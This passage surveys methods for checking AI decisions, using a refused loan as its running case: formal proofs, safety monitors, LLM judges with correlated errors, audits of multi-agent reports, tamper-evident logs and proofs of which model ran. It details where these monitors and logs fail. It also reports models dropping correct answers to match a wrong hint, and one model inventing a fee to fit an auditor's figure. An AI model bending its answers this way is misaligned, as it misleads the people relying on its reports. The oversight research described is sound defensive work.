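For a question such as which US state has the highest rate of HIV infection, the system first needs a formal statement of what the answer must satisfy. Software looks up the values in the table and records each lookup as evidence. A language model then picks an answer and writes a proof that the answer follows from those values. If the kernel accepts the proof, the system publishes the answer as verified. If the system runs out of attempts without an accepted proof, it abstains. An outsider who has the kernel and the definitions can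 recheck the proof without running the model.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 120 claims right when given the correct formal statements. It got 114 right with the lookup tools but no proofs, and 107 when it could only read the table. An AI pipeline had selected the 120 claims as unambiguous and written the formal statements, so the perfect score applies to claims that the pipeline had already formalised.

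In a later test, the model had to write each formal statement itself. The share of correct answers fell to 84.2%, below the 95% it had reached with the tools alone. Most of the shortfall was abstentions, abandoned attempts and claims that turned out to be ambiguous, which a cautious user might prefer to wrong answers. But in 4 of the 120 cases (3.3%), the model's formal statement did not match the meaning of the English sentence. For Claude Opus the figure was 1.7%. The kernel cannot catch this kind of error, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement, not against the English sentence.

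Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a related service called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer supplies a policy document, and the service turns it into rules in formal logic. Language models translate the text to be checked into the same logic, and formal methods test the translation against the rules. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" (*Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025).

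The "up to 99%" figure measures accuracy, but an auditor would care more about soundness, or how often wrong answers get through. Suppose 50 of 1,000 letters are wrong. A checker that passed every letter would be 95% accurate and catch no errors. A checker with 99% accuracy would make 10 mistakes, and all 10 could be wrong letters that it passed, a fifth of the wrong letters. "Up to" also makes 99% the best case. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* gives the figure for "unambiguous translations from natural language to formal logic", which leaves out many of the cases where the translation is most likely to go wrong.

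A small translation error can lead the checker to approve a wrong letter, even when every step of its proof is valid. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses an interest rate as its example of a decimal variable and notes that 0.05 means 5%. Suppose the lender defines the debt ratio in the same way and permits refusals above 0.40. An applicant has a ratio of 35%, but the translating model writes 35 instead of 0.35. Since 35 is greater than 0.40, the checker proves that the rule permits the refusal, although the applicant's actual ratio is below the limit.

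AWS says that the descriptions of variables matter most for translation accuracy, and it warns customers against policies that require the translation step to calculate or interpret a value. The service also produces a fidelity report that scores how well the extracted rules cover the source document and links each rule to the passage it came from. Such a report might have revealed that the parental-leave rule was missing from the lender's gate, but it can't guarantee that the next letter will be translated accurately.

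*Position* answers this objection by treating the translator as part of the untrusted proposer, with the sound checker still deciding what to accept. That is right about the formula, but the guarantee does not cover the ordinary-language letter that the applicant receives. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses Lean to check the actions that AI agents propose, cites research on translation errors that leave the checker's verdict unchanged and so cannot be detected from it. The remedy in that research is another learned model, which brings back the probabilistic checking that the proof was supposed to replace. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly objects that nobody can reason formally about the behavior of guardrails that aim to be deterministic but rely on a language model to write or apply their rules.

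The source data is a separate weakness, as one of Ren's experiments shows. Ren overwrote cells so that tables contradicted well-known facts, for instance by cutting Italy's GDP to $50. With the proofs, the system followed the table in all 20 comparisons in each of two tests. Sonnet with tools alone followed it in 16 and 18, sometimes reverting to what it had learned in training. The weaker Claude Haiku, also with tools alone, followed it in all 20 in both tests, so a perfect score did not require proofs. Following the table was the right behaviour here, but it also means that if a table is wrong by accident, the system will attach a valid proof and the label "verified" to a false statement. A certificate for the refused applicant's ratio would have the same problem if her file still listed a loan she had repaid.

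### Safety monitors

The problem is harder for machine learning in vehicles, because engineers often have no rule that defines a correct output. A common response is to stop trying to verify the component and limit the harm it can do instead. *TIGARS*, a study of driverless vehicles (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), recommends safety monitors to reduce the trust that a machine-learning component needs.

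Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) set out the architecture in a report for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Designers first define an operating envelope, a region of behaviour that is both safe and useful and that they can describe more simply than the component itself. Guards then watch for departures from it:

- An environment guard looks for conditions in which the component performs badly, such as fog.
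- A health guard looks for signs of stress in the component, for example an answer that flips when the input changes slightly.
- A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against fixed bounds.

When a guard detects trouble, a recovery function takes over. It may switch to other sensors, slow the vehicle down or stop it. The 2021 report's example keeps machine learning out of the guards, since engineers need more confidence in the guards than in the component they watch. Engineers also need to set the threshold for recovery carefully, because a vehicle that keeps stopping for no reason is not much use.

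The guards are useful only to the extent that they fail independently of the component. If five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 99% of the time. If rain degrades all five together, much of that gain disappears. A guard that reads the same faulty data as the sensor can fail along with it.

Bloomfield and colleagues identify another limit that applies to the loan. A machine-learning component may change its output sharply after a minor change in input, and a monitor may miss this if both outputs lie inside the envelope. At 43%, the lender's envelope allows both refusal and approval, so a behaviour guard would not detect that a new postcode had turned one into the other. A health guard that varied the input might detect it, but only because it queries the model again.

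### Governing actions

A lender's checks usually rely on documents that the lender or its model has gathered. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that outside institutions vouch for the facts instead. The proposal is based on how societies already govern doctors. Nobody monitors a doctor's deliberations, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a valid licence, a verified patient record and a check for interactions with other drugs.

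In the proposed system, an AI agent can plan freely but cannot carry out designated high-risk actions on its own. To prescribe a drug, it first declares the action to a hub, which issues a random identifier and a list of required evidence. The agent then collects a signed statement from each responsible service, such as one confirming that the doctor's licence is valid. Every statement carries the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another prescription. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed policy, and refuses by default. If the evidence satisfies the policy, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

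One example is software deployment, where the policy requires passing tests, approval from at least two reviewers and no serious known vulnerabilities. A lender could treat a refusal the same way, with the applicant's employer signing a statement of her income and a credit bureau doing the same for her debts. These statements would be better evidence than a document the model had read, and they might well reveal the repaid loan.

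Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. A signature proves that the bureau made a statement, but the statement can still be false. A fact may change between the check and the action, which is why the statements expire. The system enforces whatever policy the organisation wrote, even a bad one. It also cannot detect an improper reason for a permitted action, or a harmful goal pursued through steps that are each legitimate. Human institutions have the same problem, since a doctor can meet every formal requirement for a prescription and still write it for an improper purpose.

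The organisation also has to decide which actions to govern. A lender worried about unfair refusals might require signed evidence for refusals but not for approvals. With model B, every refusal would then have valid evidence of a ratio above 40%, while the approvals at 43% in other postcodes would never reach the hub. Governing approvals as well would add signed evidence to those files, but the hub would still apply its policy to each file separately.

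## Checks made by another model and reports passed up a chain

A refusal letter can contain the right ratio and every required notice and still be insulting, or too muddled for the applicant to tell what happened. A rule can forbid particular words, but it can't detect an insult made of ordinary ones. Rules also can't determine whether a reply is relevant or an argument is sound. Organisations often use a second language model to check these qualities. This model, called a judge, takes the letter and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and returns a score or a verdict.

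### What a judge's verdict rests on

A judge model's verdict is harder to recheck than a program's character count, because it depends on what the judge learned in training. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. They also gave the answering models the same questions in multiple-choice form, which they could mark exactly. One judge, a large Qwen model, passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

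The bias went beyond models from the same family. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for differences in accuracy.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for grading other models. A wrong answer counted as correct if the judge had given the same one, and a right answer counted as an error if the judge had got the question wrong. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A lender that reviews a new model with a cheaper, older one should expect the older model to reject some good answers.

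A rubric narrows the judge's task but leaves room for misreading. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) identifies two main errors. Judges accept partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement, or they add requirements that the rubric doesn't contain. If the lender's rubric asks for an explanation of how to request a review, one judge might pass a letter that mentions reviews but gives no address. Another might fail a letter that explains the process clearly because it never uses the word "appeal".

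### Judges that make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to add a second judge, preferably from another company. How much it helps depends on whether the two judges miss the same faults. Let p be the chance that a judge misses a fault, and assume it is the same for both. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both judges always miss the same letters. The chance that both miss a fault is then

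p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both judges miss a fault if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance, the amount that shared mistakes add. If each judge misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If ρ is 0.5, that rises to 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5%. A lender that assumed independence would expect 10 of every 1,000 faulty letters to get past both judges, but 55 would.

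Several studies have found that models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

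Those percentages leave out the questions that only one model got wrong, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula. Two other studies measured ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39.

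In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Among the study's six leading commercial models, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family, so switching companies made almost no difference. Pairing a commercial model with a small open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07.

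The table applies these correlations to two judges that each miss 10% of faults.

| Pair of judges | ρ | Faulty letters per 1,000 that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 10 |
| Commercial and open-weight (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 16 |
| Average pair (Kohli) | 0.39 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 60 |

These figures are illustrations, since neither study measured missed faults in letters. The second row also assumes that the open-weight models were wrong 10% of the time, when their measured error rate was about 34%. With the measured error rates, the version of the formula for unequal judges predicts that a commercial and an open-weight model would both err on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 5.5% for two commercial models. The gain is small, and the open-weight model would raise many more false alarms.

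Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli estimates that nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 carry as much information as about 2.2 independent ones, using the formula 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). Adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of these errors are debatable, because the 100 people often disagreed, but the legal test gave a similar result with a fixed answer key. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

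Some evidence points to less overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Overlap is not the same measure as correlation, but if it means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, and each judge errs 10% of the time, these figures correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Judges may share fewer mistakes when they check detailed criteria than when they give an overall preference, though none of these studies compares the two directly.

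Separate ownership doesn't show that two judges are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that requires an independent verifier to have technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions while licensing the same model and sharing its blind spots. The paper concludes that people must measure independence on the particular pair of models. The lender could do this by planting faults in 200 letters and counting how many get past both judges. If each judge misses 10%, about 2 letters would get past both with independent errors, and about 11 with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

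### An auditor that reads other agents' reports

A judge may also inherit a mistake from the material it reads. When several AI agents handle a case in turn, the last reviewer often sees their reports instead of the original documents. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested how this affects an audit.

Arslan simulated a supply chain with six agents, which handled raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distribution intake and retail intake. In each faulty run, Arslan planted one defect, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record, at one of the first five steps. Each agent checked the documents available to it and filed a report. An agent that raised an alarm reported the type of problem, the step where it suspected the fault began, and the evidence. Another model, the auditor, then tried to identify where the defect had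 entered. Arslan ran the chain with GPT-4.1 mini in all six roles and again with Claude Haiku 4.5, making 345,600 requests to each. The main auditor was a Qwen model.

Arslan preregistered a different hypothesis, that agents told to share responsibility would raise fewer alarms than agents with individual responsibility, and that this gap would widen as more companies divided the chain. The results did not support this hypothesis for either model. Arslan also planned to compare an auditor that read reports with one that read documents, but only as a descriptive analysis. The reports used differed from the version in the registered plan. The breakdown by whether the agents were right and the experiment that deleted a clause from the reports were exploratory.

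With the GPT chain, the auditor found the true origin in 26.0% of cases when given the reports and 63.9% when given the raw documents. The difference came mainly from cases in which no agent had named the right step, which made up 59.5% of those Arslan analysed. In these cases, the auditor was right 60.3% of the time with the documents but only 4.1% with the reports, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing randomly among the five steps. The auditor was following the reports, and across all the cases it chose a step that some agent had proposed 95% of the time.

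To test whether the agents' conclusions caused this, Arslan deleted only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from the reports. In the table, a conclusion counts as right if at least one agent named the true step.

| Chain | Agents' conclusion | Accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
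| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

The clause misled the auditor when it was wrong and helped when it was right. But it was only part of the problem, because when the GPT agents were wrong, the auditor still did better with the documents (60.3%) than with the shortened reports (45.2%).

Whether to delete the clause therefore depends on how reliable the agents are. Arslan expresses the net effect on accuracy, Δ, as

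Δ = P(wrong) × Δ|wrong + P(correct) × Δ|correct

Here P(wrong) is the share of cases in which the agents' conclusion is wrong, and Δ|wrong is the change in accuracy from deleting the clause in those cases. The other two terms are the equivalents for correct conclusions. Using the GPT chain's figures:

- If the agents are right half the time, deletion changes accuracy by 0.5 × 41.2 − 0.5 × 14.7, a gain of about 13 points.
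- If they are right 90% of the time, the change is 0.1 × 41.2 − 0.9 × 14.7, a loss of about 9 points.

The two effects cancel when the agents are right about 74% of the time, or about 75% for the Claude chain. The Claude agents named the true step in about 73% of the cases, and deleting the clause barely changed overall accuracy, from 63.2% to 63.5%. For the GPT chain, the formula predicts a gain of about 18.5 points, but Arslan reports an overall gain of 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%. The overall figures apparently cover a different set of cases from the table.

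This exploratory result is more convincing than most because Arslan repeated it under plans fixed before collecting the new data, which makes it less likely to be a chance finding among many comparisons. Two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also improved without the clause when the agents were wrong, by 8.5 to 39.0 points. GPT-5 still reached only 28.1% on the GPT chain, less than the smaller Qwen auditor, so more capable auditors were not necessarily more independent.

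Arslan also built a second chain, in which six vendors handled successive steps in delivering software. Deleting a wrong conclusion raised accuracy by 47.7 points for the GPT chain and 61.1 for the Claude chain. Deleting a right one did not clearly lower accuracy, probably because these reports contained enough other evidence to locate the fault. Deletion would improve accuracy here even with fairly reliable agents, so an organisation can't assume the 74% threshold from the first experiment applies to its own system. Both chains were simulations, and all their agents were small models.

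In a further test, Arslan told the auditor that there might be no defect. The auditor mostly repeated the agents' alarms, whether or not they were correct. It accused nobody in the 7,996 fault-free cases where no agent raised an alarm. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4% of cases for the GPT chain and 62.6% for the Claude chain.

A lender might divide its work similarly, with one agent reading the bank statements, another calculating the ratio and a third drafting the letter. If the first agent counts the repaid loan as an open debt and reports "debts confirmed", a reviewer that sees only the reports has little reason to object. It would be more likely to catch the error if it could see the statements. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that the operator can hide the conclusions from the auditor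 when they are unreliable. The lender could estimate how reliable the conclusions are from past cases with known answers, provided that new cases resemble the old ones.

### Checking whether the reasoning is consistent

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor who doesn't know the right answer can still read this reasoning trace and check whether the steps support the conclusion. This check doesn't show whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer.

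Chang and Geng (2026) tested this kind of audit in *RAudit*, using 500 school-level maths problems per model. They gave each model a confident but wrong hint, and some models worked out the right answer and then abandoned it. In one trace, a Llama model added 20 and 25 to get 45, then gave the total as 50 "to align with your suggestion". The auditor, another language model, flagged the contradiction and prompted the Llama model to check again, and it answered 45.

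Llama 3.3 70B got 96.2% of the problems right without the hints, 90.2% with them, and 96.6% after the audit. The other models each recovered only part of the accuracy they had lost. Chang and Geng compared the audited answers only with a single unaudited attempt, so some of the gain might have come from a second try.

The auditor's wording mattered too. When the auditor was polite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than with no audit. In one case, Claude had correctly calculated that some fees were $9,500 over budget. The auditor, which had the hint but not the right answer, remarked that the hint of $11,403 might mean a setup fee was missing. Claude then invented a setup fee to reach that figure.

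The method did less well on 1,000 questions about cause and effect. Each contained a trap, such as a third factor that explained an apparent link between two others. The auditor detected 77% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model, but the models left about half of the detected errors uncorrected. They also abandoned 21% to 32% of the answers they had got right. Overall, Llama gained 9.7 points and Claude 8.0, while the other three models changed little.

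In 51 cases, no form of the audit led any model to the right answer. The reasoning was orderly and supported the conclusion, but both were wrong, so an auditor looking for contradictions had none to find. The same problem arises with the refused loan. The trace "the ratio is 43%, the limit is 40%, so refuse" is internally consistent, and models A, B and C could all produce it.

The choice of auditor can also change the result. With GPT-4o as judge, criticism seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct 30 more answers than it spoiled. When the stronger GPT-5.2 judged the same responses, criticism appeared to spoil 11 more answers than it corrected. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may respond better to criticism, but a lender would still need to test its auditor before relying on a clean report.

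*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes spreading such audits over many checkers so that no single one decides. The system splits a trace into segments and sends each to programs, language models or people, depending on its difficulty. Checkers commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's, and a shared ledger records the results. Each checker sees only fragments, which protects the vendor's full reasoning from copying. But a checker might miss a contradiction if the conflicting statements, such as "45" and "50", ended up in different segments.

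Huang and colleagues prove that the system rarely approves the wrong result, even with some dishonest participants. The proof assumes that honest checkers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for language models given the correlations measured by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues. In the worked example, language-model checkers err 5% of the time, but in an experiment on 200 annotated traces, even the best single model was wrong about a third of the time.

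On those traces, TRUST was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote and 67.7% for the best single model. It kept a small lead when Huang and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the votes. On a second set of 200 questions, TRUST was right only 34.1% of the time, while one model working alone scored 60.9%. That model strongly favoured traces it had written itself, which may have raised its score.

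Adding people produced the best result. In an audit of ten maths problems with fifteen doctoral students, the combined system achieved an F1 score of 0.89, against 0.77 for people alone. The score fell to 0.40 when Huang and colleagues cut the traces at random or at fixed lengths instead of by their logical structure. With only ten problems, a few different verdicts could have changed these scores considerably.

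## Logs, replay and proofs of which model ran

A judge model cannot determine from the refusal letter which version of the lender's model produced it, or whether somebody changed the applicant's file afterwards. Checking these provenance and record claims requires evidence from the time of the decision.

### What a record needs to contain

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When a complaint arrives months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with what instructions and settings, and who had approved it. In many organisations, investigators would have to piece this together from configuration files, development tools and email threads.

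For the refused loan, a useful record would have eight parts.

| Part of the record | What an auditor could not establish without it |
|---|---|
| Input | Whether the model received the applicant's actual income and debts |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the model read the current lending policy or an old one |
| System instructions | What the lender and the vendor told the model to do with every application |
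| Model version | Whether the version that the lender approved gave the answer |
| Sampling settings | How much chance entered the answer, and how to run the model again |
| Output | Whether the letter matches what the model returned |
| Gate verdict | Which rules the gate applied, and whether it repaired the letter |
| Human action | Whether an officer reviewed the refusal before it went out |

The system instructions, the standing text sent to the model with every request, may be the hardest part to obtain. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe them as a stack in which the model's developer writes one layer, the application's developer adds another, and users can sometimes add their own. These parties often cannot see each other's layers. Most providers of large models keep theirs confidential and can change them at short notice. A lender that rents its model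 can therefore log every instruction it wrote and still not know what else the model received.

Even the full text of the system instructions would not show how the model behaved. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve. If the log contains the instruction "ignore the applicant's postcode", an auditor can tell what the lender asked for, but not whether the model did it.

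A vendor may also delete its records before anyone disputes a decision. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers a setting with no retention. A loan applicant who complains after six months therefore depends on the records the lender saved.

Saving everything creates a privacy problem because the record contains her finances. The software that Ojewale and colleagues built can store hashes of requests and responses instead of the text. An auditor can't read a hash or run a model on it, so the lender still has to keep the originals somewhere safer. The auditor can then use the hashes to confirm that the originals match what was logged.

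### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, each entry has a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end, and H is the function that calculates the fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so they start the chain with the fixed word "GENESIS".

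The loan might produce the three entries below. The four-character fingerprints are invented, and real ones have 64 characters.

| i | Entry e_i | Fingerprint h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, application received, ratio 43% | H(GENESIS ‖ e_1) = a91f |
| 2 | 09:15, model version 7 answered "refuse" | H(a91f ‖ e_2) = 3c07 |
| 3 | 09:40, officer approved the refusal | H(3c07 ‖ e_3) = e5d2 |

Suppose someone later changes "version 7" to "version 6". An auditor who recalculates the chain gets a different fingerprint for the second entry, say 7b40 instead of the recorded 3c07. If the forger also replaces 3c07 with 7b40, the mismatch moves to the third entry, whose recorded fingerprint was calculated from 3c07.

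But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate the third fingerprint too, and the altered chain will then pass every internal check. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this holds only if the auditor has something outside the log to compare it with. If the lender had sent the latest fingerprint to a regulator every evening, both kinds of tampering would show. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamping and digital signatures for stronger protection, though signatures help less when the lender is the suspected forger and holds the signing key.

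A valid chain can also omit events. Suppose the lender ran the application twice, got an approval and then a refusal, and logged only the refusal. Every fingerprint would still match. Ojewale and colleagues call the verified timeline complete only "relative to the stored log". An auditor could look for missing entries by comparing the log with records that the lender doesn't control. All four vendors in Ansari's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS) meter each request for billing. If the vendor billed for 10,400 requests and the log has 10,000, the lender would need to account for the other 400.

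An entry can also be false when it is written. The logging software may copy "version 7" from a settings file that nobody updated when version 8 went live, or an officer may click "approved" without opening the case, and the chain would preserve either error. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even an accurate log gives the order of events without showing that one caused another.

### Running the model again

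With a good enough record, an auditor can try to replay an output by sending the same input to the same model with the same settings and comparing the new answer with the recorded one. A different answer might suggest that the record is wrong or that someone has swapped the model, but the same model can also give different answers to the same input.

Part of this is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Recording the seed, the number that determines the random choices, makes this step repeatable. So does always taking the most probable token, a setting called temperature zero.

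The answers can still vary, because computers round their results. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The chips that run language models split long sums into parts, and a different split can change the last digits of the total.

The split depends partly on other customers, because servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with showing, in September 2025, that this is the main source of variation at temperature zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch even though a request may land in a different batch each time. The numerical differences are tiny,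 but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. The refused applicant's result could therefore, in principle, have depended on how busy the server was. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests of hosted models in which supposedly identical runs produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task scores.

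Engineers can prevent this by making the chip add in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows the chip, which is fast partly because it adapts to the batch. Zhao and colleagues timed one step of text generation for 32 requests at 19.4 milliseconds normally and 88.4 milliseconds with the fixed order. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the server's output by 56%, because all 11 requests in the batch had to use the slower method.

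Zhao and colleagues developed a more efficient method, which relies on the fact that most standard calculations give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, provided the batch size stays the same. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches filled to a fixed size with dummy entries. The step took 32.6 milliseconds, and the outputs were identical in their tests on three large models, including a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. *LLM-42* instead generates text the fast way, checks it, and redoes it where the check fails, so most of the overhead falls on the requests that need repeatable answers. These results support the conclusion of *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that exact reproducibility is a solvable engineering problem.

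Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical outputs only when the weights, settings, hardware and software are the same and the model is divided among the chips in the same way. A regulator who replayed an honest lender's decision on different chips could get a different letter, so the record also needs to include the hardware and software versions.

How much a match proves depends on the length of the output. If the lender's model returns only "approve" or "refuse", a match is weak evidence, because many other models would also refuse an applicant at 43%. Reproducing a 300-word letter exactly is much stronger evidence. Without repeatable serving, a single mismatch proves little, but several replays can still help. If 20 replays gave 11 refusals and 9 approvals, the model was about as likely to approve the applicant as to refuse.

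### Evidence of which model ran

If the lender runs the replay on its own servers, the auditor still relies on the lender to load the right model. Several techniques reduce that reliance.

The simplest method is a commitment to the weights. The lender calculates a short string from the weights file and a secret key, then publishes it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a sealed envelope. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the lender cannot later claim to have committed to different ones, because only the original file and key will match the string. However, the lender could still commit to one model and run another.

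Trusted hardware addresses that gap. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that signs a statement about the code it has loaded. An auditor can check the signature and compare the attested code and weights with the version the lender approved. Google already rents out isolated machines that produce such attestations, and NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips support the same kind of isolation. According to Ansari, however, none of the four vendors offers attestation through the interface customers use to query its models, because of a product decision rather than missing technology. A lender that hosts its own model could probably use attestation sooner than one that rents access to a model.

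A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the machine. The lender proves mathematically that it knows weights θ that match the published commitment and satisfy

y = f(θ, x)

where x is the application, y is the answer and f is the calculation that the model performs. The auditor can check the proof without learning the weights. If the model samples its answers, f has to include the seed and the sampling settings, since otherwise it has no single output. Researchers have demonstrated such proofs for small models. For the largest models, Ansari describes the extra time and computation as orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability. Some researchers cut the cost by verifying only selected parts of the calculation, or by combining proofs with trusted hardware.

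An auditor with no cooperation from the operator can fall back on statistics. Given a reference copy of the approved model, the auditor sends the same prompts to the copy and to the lender's interface and compares the answers. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, suggests measuring the gap with the total variation distance:

δ = ½ Σ |P_served(w) − P_ref(w)|

The sum runs over all possible next tokens w. Many commercial interfaces return only text, so the auditor has to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers, which can take many queries. Suppose the approved model refuses a borderline application 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute refuses it 50% of the time, so δ is 0.1. By the standard formula, about 190 queries give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the substitute refuses 59% of the time, the auditor needs about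 19,000.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the auditor must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The file has not changed since the lender published the string | That the lender ran this file | One pass over the file |
| Trusted hardware | A genuine chip loaded the stated code and weights | The chip's maker, the signing keys and whoever reviewed the code | Needs suitable chips, which are on sale |
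| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights give this answer for this input | The cryptography, and the program that defines f | Demonstrated for small models, far too slow for the largest |
| Statistical test | Any difference on the test prompts is probably too small for the test to detect | That the reference copy is right, and that the operator doesn't treat test queries specially | Hundreds to tens of thousands of queries in the example |

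The proofs also don't show that x is the application the customer submitted. If the lender's software dropped part of her income before passing the application to the model, a proof that y = f(θ, x) would still be valid. Neither that proof nor a credit bureau's signature on a statement about her debts shows that the underlying facts are true.

### A secret rule, applied consistently

Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography to make automated decisions accountable well before language models were widely used. They considered decisions such as tax audits, visas and credit, where publishing the rule might let people game it or might expose private data. They also noted that even when a rule is published, a person can still wonder whether officials applied it in her case or singled her out.

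Their answer is procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker applied the same announced rules in every case. An agency commits to its rule before it sees any applications. With each decision, it can supply a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule gives this result for this person. The person learns that the agency treated her by the same rule as everyone else, without learning the rule. If she sues, a court can order the agency to open the commitment and confirm that nobody has changed the rule since. A blog post on the same work, *accountable algorithms* (2016), describes this as oversight with "partial transparency".

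The proof of consistency also works for a neural network, at least if the network is small enough. A commitment works the same way whether or not anyone can understand the model's inner workings. Such a proof would be useful to the lender because it would rule out a manager secretly replacing the model's answer to help a friend.

Opening a commitment is much less useful when it contains model weights instead of a written rule. A court might read the rule "refuse above 40%, but only in these postcodes" and declare it unlawful. With weights, the court would find billions of numbers and would have to learn about the rule from the model's results, as an outside auditor does. It could have an expert run the model on test applications, and the commitment would still help by guaranteeing that the expert was testing the model the lender had committed to.

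Consistency is also a weaker standard than it sounds. Model B refuses applicants above 40% only in certain postcodes, but it applies the same function to every application, so a lender using it could prove procedural regularity for every refusal.

Kroll and colleagues say that applying a rule consistently doesn't make it good policy, and that proving software matches its specification doesn't show that the specification is lawful. A trained model often has no separate specification to check it against, because its weights are the only complete statement of the rule. Kroll and colleagues also point out that choosing a system nobody can interpret is a design decision, for which someone can be answerable.

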